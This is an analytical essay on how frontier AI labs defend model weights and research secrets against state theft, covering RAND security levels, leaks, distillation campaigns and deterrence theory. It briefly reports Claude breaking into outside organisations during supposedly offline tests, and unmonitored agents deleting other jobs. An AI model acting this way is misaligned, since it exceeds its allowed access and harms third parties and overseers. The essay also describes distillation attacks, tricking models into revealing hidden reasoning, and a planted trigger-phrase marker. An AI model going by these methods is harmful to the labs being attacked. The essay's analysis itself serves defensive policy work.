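Suppose a rival state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing a model worth 1,000, at a cost of 50 including the expected penalty. Its expected gain from theft is 250. It could instead copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, with an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 300, at a cost of 30. The expected gain from distillation is 210, so the rival prefers theft. The lab then strengthens its security until an attempted theft has only a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected gain from theft drops to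 50, so the rival switches to distillation and loses only 40 of its original expected gain.

A rival's switch from theft to distillation is still a gain for the defender. If the rival could have used either method all along and chose theft, it must have thought distillation was worth less. Distillation campaigns against American labs are the obvious current example, and they give the distiller less than theft would. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that a distiller never downloads the weights or source code, so the model remains a black box. The distiller also has to keep querying the lab's own service. The lab can cut off that access by detecting and closing the accounts, but it can't cut off access to a stolen copy.

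Forcing a thief to change methods generally helps the defender if the new method yields less, takes longer, costs more or carries a greater risk of discovery. It helps little if another lab has a similar model and weaker defences. If three companies are within weeks of one another, spies shut out of the best-protected one can steal a nearly equivalent model from the others. The country then gets most of the benefit only when the last of the three improves its security, which favours common minimum standards over leaving each company to decide.

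Stronger defences could leave the defender worse off if they push spies to a method that does other harm. Spies who cannot get in through the network may pressure employees or their families instead. Lohn noted that Beijing already used inducements and coercion to bring AI researchers to China.

The effect is harder to judge when stronger defences push a state from stealing weights to stealing research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to attack such secrets. The secrets cannot be locked up like a single file, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a spy may pick one up from a short conversation or by seeing a screen. If Aschenbrenner is right that these secrets are currently worth more than the weights, a rival that switched to them might do better than before, which would mean it had misjudged its options earlier.

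Displacement matters less if the rival is already using every method available. A government that can fund chip smuggling, espionage and distillation at the same time has no unused method to fall back on, so closing one reduces the total it obtains. Displacement is the greatest problem when an intelligence service's skilled staff can work on only a few targets at once.

When productive Stasi informants stopped reporting, the flow of information to their sectors fell over the following years, which is some evidence that the Stasi could not replace them quickly. The draft explains that moving informants between sectors was difficult because most had specialised training and had built careers in particular companies. Few of them stopped because West German counter-intelligence had caught them, but losing a source should have much the same effect whatever the reason. Hackers can probably change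 targets faster than these informants could change sectors.

### Delay

Even a defence that eventually fails can be worth having, because an AI model loses value quickly. V is only the difference in value between the stolen model and whatever the rival could build or download for free. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the US export agency exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones from its rule on model weights, on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal them. If Chinese models trail by about six months, a stolen American model may be worth little to a Chinese developer soon after it turns six months old.

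Suppose, again for illustration, that a stolen model loses half its value every six months. A model worth 1,000 today is worth 500 if the theft takes six months longer, and 250 if it takes a year longer. With C + qS unchanged at 50, the break-even chance rises from 5 per cent to 10 per cent and then 20 per cent. A defence that only slows spies down can therefore deter some of them.

Delay is less useful against an intelligence service that gains lasting access to a lab, because the service can take each new model as it appears. A year's delay then deprives it of only one year's models. Stolen models may also help the rival build its own successors to them. The Cipher Brief column warned that unreleased models designed to automate AI research could help Chinese developers create the next generation. The rival would gain part of such a model's value before the model became outdated.

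A model that can help design a bioweapon or find flaws in a power grid's software can still do so after better models appear, so delaying its theft helps only if others use the time to prepare. For software flaws, this means installing fixes, which Lohn considered the hard part. Some systems cannot easily be shut down or restarted, and others have crashed after an update. Attackers can also work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, and with AI they can do this before slower users have installed the fix.

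## How well are the leading AI labs defended against states?

A state deciding whether to steal a model has to estimate its chance of success. Nobody has published a credible figure for that chance at any frontier lab. The nearest substitute is RAND's (2024) scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5.

### What the five levels require

The RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. They listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method. They defined one security level for each class of attacker, and every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

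| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Commercial security products, two-step logins, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, monitoring for insider threats, two independent layers of protection |
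| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how much data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, a few highly trusted suppliers, eight layers |

RAND (2024) estimated in its press release that an amateur had a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software a model runs on, while the best-resourced states had a chance above 80 per cent. These figures assume a victim with the security of an average technology company, and they cover only one step towards stealing the weights, not the whole theft.

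The growing number of layers matters because a thief has to get through all of them. If each layer stopped half of the attempts that reached it, two layers would let through 25 per cent of attempts, four about 6 per cent, and eight 0.4 per cent. Even 0.4 per cent would tempt the rival in the earlier example that wanted a $100 billion model, since it broke even at 0.23 per cent. Real layers are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because an employee with legitimate access may pass several at once.

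RAND defines its higher security levels more cautiously. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the equipment did not exist, including secure hardware for running a model for customers without exposing its weights. RAND thought some of the work could take years and labs would probably need help from national security agencies.

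The labs would need help partly because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that prepares only for publicly known attacks will therefore underestimate what states can do.

In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described an attempt to reach the top level, SL5, sooner. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American labs to have the option of SL5 by about 2028. She thought that labs, cloud companies and the government would have to build it together, but that a lab could reach SL4 without such coordination.

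### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the *Financial Times* on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what a lab needs against China, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

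A lab that has not finished the SL3 measures may still be vulnerable to its own employees, whom a foreign spy service can bribe or threaten. RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, and called insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

The labs' secrets were also becoming more valuable. In the same week, US officials disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries that threatened some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and government secrets, though the officials did not consider the danger immediate or widespread.

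In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Compared with the December 2026 reports, her estimate suggests that the leading labs gained less than one level in eighteen months. But both ratings are informal, and RAND warned that even experts disagree about whether a real system meets a given level.

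The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which in May 2025 introduced a security standard designed to protect its model weights against non-state attackers. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic's measures protect against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other frontier developer met the standard needed to stop such attackers.

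Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which. This may keep useful information from attackers, but it makes the controls harder for outsiders to judge.

Anthropic's admission about itself is more believable than a boast, because the company gains little by confessing a weakness. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, since it cannot inspect their systems and looks better if they are no safer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that reports of this kind still rely largely on self-reporting. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust set up to oversee Anthropic can ask for an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

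OpenAI has tightened its security too, according to a 2025 *Financial Times* report summarised by Babel, a Ukrainian news site. It limited knowledge of new algorithms to small groups, and employees working on one model had to check that a colleague belonged to the group before discussing it in a shared office. It kept much of its technology on computers disconnected from the internet, blocked outside connections unless somebody approved them, and required fingerprint scans for some rooms.

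Several of these measures resemble items from RAND's upper levels, yet the December report put OpenAI at SL3 or below. Each RAND level is a complete set of protections, so strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Even if a lab disconnects its main store of weights from the internet, a thief could steal a less protected copy kept elsewhere.

Google and Meta do not seem to have published an equivalent assessment of their own defences. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' policies. These policies describe what companies intend to do as their models become more dangerous, which may be far from what they do now.

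On 29 April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine American companies, including Google and Meta, whether they could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese attackers and how many people had privileged access to the weights. The senators asked for answers by 26 May (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026), but the companies do not appear to have made any public.

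Chinese labs seem to have disclosed even less. Many of their models have little need of protection against theft, because anyone can download the weights. In August 2026 Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, named DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the Chinese open models with strong coding ability (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). RAND excluded openly released models from its framework, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. But Chinese labs still have unreleased models and research methods to protect.

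### Would a lab notice a thief?

Several accidents in 2026 are relevant here, though none involved a state stealing weights. Anthropic ran 141,006 cybersecurity tests in which its Claude model was supposed to have no internet access. A configuration error gave the model access in a handful of cases, and it broke into outside organisations. The earliest breach was in April, but Anthropic found the breaches only in July, when it checked its records after a similar failure at OpenAI. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many security professionals would regard this as "sloppy".

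rud.is described another case from the August report. AI agents working for an Anthropic employee ran without monitoring on computers that held very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents through the deletions. In a separate incident, contractors used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work, and Anthropic discovered this through an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors did not get the weights.

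A professional spy would take more care to stay hidden than the agent that deleted the jobs, so these incidents suggest that a state could expect a fairly low chance of discovery. That weakens deterrence by punishment as well as by denial, since a victim cannot retaliate for a theft it has not noticed. However, Anthropic looks worse than its competitors here partly because it publishes more about its own mistakes.

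### What higher security would cost

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access. She warned that these steps could slow the development of new models.

Isolation is hard for a company that sells access to its models over the internet. Thiergart considered it an open question whether a lab at SL5, RAND's top security level, could serve customers at all. SL5 also calls for software and hardware made by the lab itself or by an extremely reliable source, and Thiergart thought there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States.

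RAND's experts disagreed most sharply over how many staff should be authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut that number to a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Government methods for controlling staff would also be hard to apply at the labs. A large share of the labs' technical employees are not American citizens, and Thiergart said that the US security clearance system was too slow for the industry. She also thought that dividing information between teams as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

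Some useful steps are much cheaper. In 2024 RAND named seven priorities, including keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, hiring outside specialists to test the defences, and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. Few labs had adopted any of them widely, though RAND thought all seven were feasible within a year. Part of the gap therefore came from the labs' priorities rather than technical limits.

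Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed with Aschenbrenner that competition discourages labs from tightening security on their own. In his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he wrote that no lab was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He added that a company might never face consequences for a breach if neither it nor the public finds out.

Suppose a security measure costs a lab $200 million in lost time and lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the lab $1 billion and the rest of the country $9 billion. The measure is worth $500 million to the country as a whole but only $50 million to the lab, so the lab turns it down.

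A common security requirement would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, at least among American labs. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs should "be required to do a lot more". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do, and mentions SL4 in its industry recommendations. Thiergart preferred incentives for labs that reach a certain security level, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

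Anthropic has also begun to study what the highest level of security would involve. In October 2026 it announced that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under "extreme security practices". The prototype may help the company estimate the cost, but it does not protect the models the company already uses.

### Is defence against a determined state hopeless?

Some people think labs should not bother trying to stop the most capable states. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who hold the second view or think protection would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

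Brundage takes their case seriously. An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to block them all. States can also spend enormous sums, and he cites a reported cost of about $1 billion for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's heavily guarded uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. He also accepts that extreme secrecy might slow American research enough to destroy the lead it was supposed to protect.

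Governments' own record gives little reason to think that state involvement alone would solve the problem. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. RAND also counted several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that had suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Protection equivalent to that required for top secret information is only one item in RAND's much longer list of SL5 measures.

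Brundage replies that a lab does not have to protect everything equally well. Model weights are well suited to protection because the file is very large and hardly anyone needs to handle it directly. Customers and most researchers only need the model's answers. A lab could keep the weights in something like a vault, with narrow, closely watched channels for questions and answers.

The file's size helps because a lab can limit how fast data leaves its data centre. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out, while the same connection could still carry well over 100,000 words of answers every second. A lab with hundreds of millions of users would need a higher limit, and at 100 megabytes a second the file could leave in under three hours. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others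 calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

Brundage also cites successes. Companies routinely protect the secret keys that underpin encrypted web traffic, and nobody has detonated a stolen nuclear weapon in an American city. The nuclear case supports his argument better than he claims, because Soviet spies stole information about how to build the bomb, which resembles a lab's research secrets, while the weapons themselves, which resemble model weights, stayed under guard.

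Natanz is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because the attackers there had to get a small program in, while a thief of weights has to get a huge file out. For the same reason, Brundage's argument gives little reassurance about sabotage, which Thiergart expects to become more tempting as AI systems take over more AI research.

He wants stealing a model to cost far more than building an equivalent one. If the thief expected no penalty, an operation as expensive as Stuxnet would need a better than even chance of success to be worth attempting for a $2 billion model, about what GPT-5 reportedly cost to develop. But RAND warned that a state which already has the hackers and tools can mount one more operation for much less than the full cost. If that operation cost $100 million, a 5 per cent chance would be enough. The comparison with building a model doesn't apply to a state that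 cannot get the chips to train one.

Partial protection can deter theft because states have limited capacity for their most difficult operations. RAND defines SL4 as protection against attacks that leading state hackers can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 as protection against the handful they make their top priority. A lab at SL3 is exposed to both. If it reached SL4, a rival would have to break in with one of its few top-priority operations, which it could have used elsewhere.

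According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as labs check customers more carefully and make distillation harder. A lab that blocks distillation before it secures its weights could therefore encourage weight theft, which is more damaging.

Brundage doubts that labs can protect most of their research secrets at an acceptable cost. He is less worried about this than Aschenbrenner, because he thinks ideas are useful only to those with the computing hardware to apply them. But if Aschenbrenner is right that these secrets can make up for a lack of computing power, a rival short of chips would have the most use for them.

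## What have states and rival firms taken from AI labs so far?

Rival companies have copied a great deal from AI labs through the labs' paid services, and a few employees have taken documents or recordings. Known thefts of model weights are very rare, and nobody has publicly proven one by a state. If weak security invites theft, states should have stolen from the labs many times by now, because for several years the leading labs have kept valuable models behind defences that are too weak, on RAND's scale, to stop a determined state.

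### Model weights

Few cases of weight theft are known, as Reuters noted in its report on letters that Representative Ro Khanna sent on 30 September 2026. The best-known leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately, not from spies. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an old model from the French lab Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

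The public learned of these leaks because someone published the file. A spy service would keep its copy secret, so a list of known leaks will mostly include thefts by people who wanted others to see what they took.

### Research secrets

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the indictment, as described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files covered the infrastructure for training models rather than the models themselves. They described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom networking component.

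While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded another. In a document he circulated that November, he claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said his company would "replicate and upgrade" it, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China.

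In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of that proof, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

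Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads ended, and the judge's ruling concerned what he knew and intended during them. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

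The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. It is unclear whether any Chinese company received the files. When prosecutors first charged him, they did not allege that he had passed on specific stolen data, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024).

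Google said it acted quickly once it discovered the problem, but Ding had uploaded files for almost a year, and he still worked there in December 2023, when he downloaded them to his own computer. The case is good evidence that easy access tempts insiders, though weak evidence about whether it tempts states.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, according to a July 2024 *New York Times* report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders cannot check that belief. Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, warned its board after the breach that the company was doing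 too little to keep China out.

A second case at OpenAI is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, its security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi citizen, with illegally intercepting conversations.

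Prosecutors alleged that the OpenAI employee had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. But in November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens allegedly of OpenAI meetings. The judge released him on bond, saying there was "no spy story" at that point, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*.

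Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The company found the recorder quickly, about two days after it was installed. But if the allegations are right, he had been recording meetings throughout September.

### Attempts by state hackers

Google reported in September 2026 that hackers it links to the Chinese state were going after proprietary AI research and models. Their targets went well beyond AI labs and included organisations that use AI in government, the military, healthcare and the media, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Better security at the labs would not protect these other targets.

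The security firm Proofpoint identified a phishing campaign (tricking people into giving up their passwords) by a group it calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. Since at least April 2025, the group has targeted AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. These specialists have no access to model weights, but they may know what the US government plans to do about AI. A rival government would want to know this whether it was motivated by greed or fear.

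These reports describe what the hackers sought. A phishing message shows interest in a target but does not prove that the sender got anything.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer pays for ordinary access to a strong model, sends it a large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The training adjusts the weaker model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The practice is common and often legitimate. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and some sell tools for it. American labs object when a rival does it at scale, behind false identities, to build a competing model.

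A strong model's answers can help train a rival model in four ways, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). They can supply new training examples. They can expose the strong model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Many American labs hide this reasoning, but users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. The strong model can also remove errors and duplicates from the rival's data and grade the rival model's work.

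Grading matters most when a task has no easily checked answer. Suppose a Chinese lab wants a model that can rewrite old banking software in a modern programming language. The lab has its own model write ten versions of a program and uses an American model to judge which one kept every feature of the original. It then adjusts its model to make the best version more likely. Without the American model, the lab would have had to build its own grader or hire people to do the grading.

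Distillation also saves Chinese companies computing power, because the strong model runs on American chips. Once one Chinese company has improved its model this way and released the weights, other companies can distil from that model without contacting an American lab.

### The scale of the campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from its Claude models in over 16 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

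CNAS compared the extracted data with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek used in the stage of R1's training where the model imitates good answers. CNAS wrote that the extracted data would be larger "by orders of magnitude" even after dividing it among the three companies. Its own figures support a smaller difference, since an equal split gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. The companies may not have taken equal shares.

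The companies allegedly spread their requests across networks of fake accounts and replaced each account as Anthropic closed it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

American agencies have since backed the companies' complaints. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six firms based in China of distilling Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Their support makes the accusations more credible,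 but outsiders cannot inspect the underlying account records, and no court appears to have tested the accusations.

It is much harder to say how much the distillers gained. Measuring it directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the extracted data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that analysts do not have. Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because they learned from American answers or because their developers put their limited computing power into useful skills.

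CNAS therefore relied on indirect evidence, chiefly that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put this much effort into distillation if it were useless. That is a good argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China went further in a joint November report, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. This may be true, but nobody has published a measurement that shows it.

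### Acts of states and acts of companies

The deterrence model describes governments, so it matters whether Beijing directs these campaigns. The two House committees reported that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help sustain leading Chinese developers through heavy losses. The Chinese government therefore has a stake in these companies' success, but it could support them without ordering them to distil American models.

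CNAS suspected coordination because the three campaigns that Anthropic identified used similar methods. The CNAS paper also describes a chain of intermediaries that resell access to American models, which offers a simpler explanation. Companies that use the same resellers and tricks would run similar campaigns even if no official had coordinated them.

Beijing has long denied sponsoring hacking and describes itself as a victim of it. Chinese commentary on the AI dispute has also attacked the accusers' motives. After the chairs of the two House committees asked the American delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese models, Chinese industry experts called the request politically driven, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times. Chinese companies could still have distilled American models even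 if the request was political. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, criticized Chinese AI companies, saying they "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS took "shortcuts" to mean distillation, though the word could cover other practices too.

Beijing could probably stop well-known companies from running networks of false accounts if it wanted to, and Americans may take its inaction as approval. According to the signal argument, Beijing makes the same kind of inference about Washington when it sees unguarded labs, and either side could be wrong.

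The distillation campaigns also allow a rough test of the signal argument. Anthropic named three companies in February, the White House complained of "industrial-scale campaigns" in an April memorandum, and the agencies' September list had six names. We would expect the list to grow if public complaints with little punishment behind them made the distillers bolder. But it may have grown only because the agencies looked at campaigns against four developers' models, while Anthropic had reported only on its own. Continued distillation would fit the opportunity argument equally well.

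### Why are there so few known thefts of weights?

There are at least four possible explanations for the missing thefts, and more than one may be true. Each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What investigators might find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Undetected theft | A hidden marker from an American model inside a foreign one, a defector's account, or traces of copying in old logs |
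| Undisclosed theft | Whistleblowers, declassified files, or a sudden and unexplained security overhaul at a lab |
| No serious attempt | Few failed attacks on weight storage in the labs' private records |
| A cheaper route through distillation | More attacks on weights after labs make distillation harder |

Undetected theft is plausible because the labs have been slow to notice other problems. Suppose that a lab notices 30 per cent of thefts and that half of those become public, so that each theft has a 15 per cent chance of coming to light. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.85^5, or about 44 per cent, if there had been five thefts, and about 4 per cent if there had been twenty. If these invented figures are roughly right, the lack of public reports is strong evidence against dozens of thefts but weak evidence against a few.

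Distillation makes a stolen model harder to recognise, because a Chinese model that sounds like Claude may have been trained on Claude's answers instead of copied from its weights. For better proof, a lab could train its model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase that nobody would type by chance. A foreign model that gave the same reply would probably contain the stolen weights. But the lab could run this test only if the rival released the model or sold access to it, and a spy service could use its copy in private.

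If some thefts have gone undetected, the opportunity argument is stronger than the public evidence suggests. Those thefts would add little support to the signal argument, because a rival can't infer much from the lack of a response if it knows the victim hasn't noticed the theft.

Other thefts may have gone undisclosed. OpenAI kept a 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, labs have commercial reasons to stay quiet, and many of RAND's experts knew of state attacks that had never become public.

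An undisclosed theft would best support the signal argument, because a rival that knew Washington had discovered the theft and done nothing would have some reason to doubt Washington's resolve. But only the two governments would know whether this had happened, since a government that hides a theft may also hide its retaliation.

Perhaps the rivals have not tried very hard, which would fit Aschenbrenner's and Lohn's view that China was slow to take an interest. The labs must know how often attackers have gone after their weights, and a count of failed attempts would be the best test of this explanation. If the count is small, then weak security alone did not invite theft, because the labs were poorly guarded for years and rivals able to steal the weights mostly left them alone. They might not continue to do so, because the models are becoming more valuable.

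Distillation may also have been enough for Chinese companies. It gave them much of what they wanted without a break-in, and it works however well a lab guards its weights. If so, weak security did invite predation, but the weakness was in the labs' control over their customers. Distillation is also the best public evidence for the opportunity argument, since the companies used a method that was cheap, hard to block and unlikely to bring much punishment.

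This explains the behaviour of companies better than that of spy services. A company wants to improve its own product, and a large collection of good answers helps. A spy service may want a particular model that the lab does not sell, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it cannot distil that model without being able to query it.

Spies can get similar abilities in other ways. In October 2026 the security firm TrendAI described suspected Chinese hackers who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during a live break-in and reached the model through outside resellers. Spies could also wait for a free model to catch up. The House committees cited an American developer's finding that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, five months after that model appeared.

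## Does looking irresolute invite challenges?

The signal argument works only if states judge one another by past conduct. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether states do this even after open military confrontations, which are much clearer evidence of weakness than a badly protected server.

The idea that looking irresolute invites challenges owes most to Thomas Schelling, an American economist and leading Cold War deterrence theorist. He argued that a country's commitments are interdependent, so if the United States failed to respond to a Soviet probe in one place, Moscow would probe harder elsewhere. In its strong form, the claim applies across opponents, regions and issues. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, give the example of a state whose conduct in a territorial dispute in Asia changes what a different opponent expects of it in a dispute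 over a regime in Europe. Harry Truman reasoned this way in 1950, when he said that failing to respond in Korea "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". The theory won wide acceptance because its logic was clear and leaders could use it to decide what to do, but few people had tested it.

### How a concession could attract a challenge

Game theorists start from the fact that a challenger does not know how much the defender would lose by fighting. Suppose a challenger wants something worth 55 to each side. The defender's loss from fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the defender gives way if that loss would be above 55, so the chance that it gives way is 45 per cent. If the challenger would lose 60 when the defender resists, its average payoff from making the demand is 0.45 × 55 − 0.55 × 60, or about −8, and it leaves the defender alone.

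Suppose the defender gave way last year to a smaller demand, worth 40. Only a defender with a cost above 40 would have done so. Three quarters of the range from 40 to 100 lies above 55, so the chance that the defender gives way again is 75 per cent. The demand is now worth about 26 to the challenger on average, so the challenger makes it. A defender that foresees this has a reason to resist the first demand even if what is demanded is hardly worth a fight.

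The calculation assumes that the defender's cost of fighting is the same in both disputes. If the challenger thinks the disputes have nothing in common, its estimate of the chance that the defender gives way stays at 45 per cent. Let r be the probability the challenger assigns to the earlier dispute being a good guide to the new one. The chance that the defender gives way is then 0.45 + 0.30r. The demand is worth making once that chance exceeds about 52 per cent, which takes an r of roughly 0.24. The disagreement between Schelling's followers and their critics is mostly about how large r is.

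### The sceptics

In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Ted Hopf studied what Soviet leaders concluded from American behaviour in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. That period includes the American defeat in Vietnam, which on Schelling's theory should have badly damaged American credibility. Hopf found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing from it about how the United States would behave in Europe or East Asia. But John Orme had argued in 1992 that in several cases Soviet leaders did take earlier American inaction for a lack of resolve.

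In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer tried to explain why such inferences might not form, testing deterrence theory against social psychology in a series of crises before the First World War. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. When an adversary backs down, the other side welcomes the retreat, attributes it to the circumstances of that crisis, and learns nothing about the next one. When an adversary stands firm, the other side attributes this to the adversary's character and expects more of the same. On this account, a state can earn a reputation for firmness among its adversaries but not one for weakness.

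Mercer's psychological argument is incomplete, because circumstances can recur. A challenger that thinks its opponent gave way because the opponent's army was busy elsewhere will expect it to give way again as long as that army stays busy.

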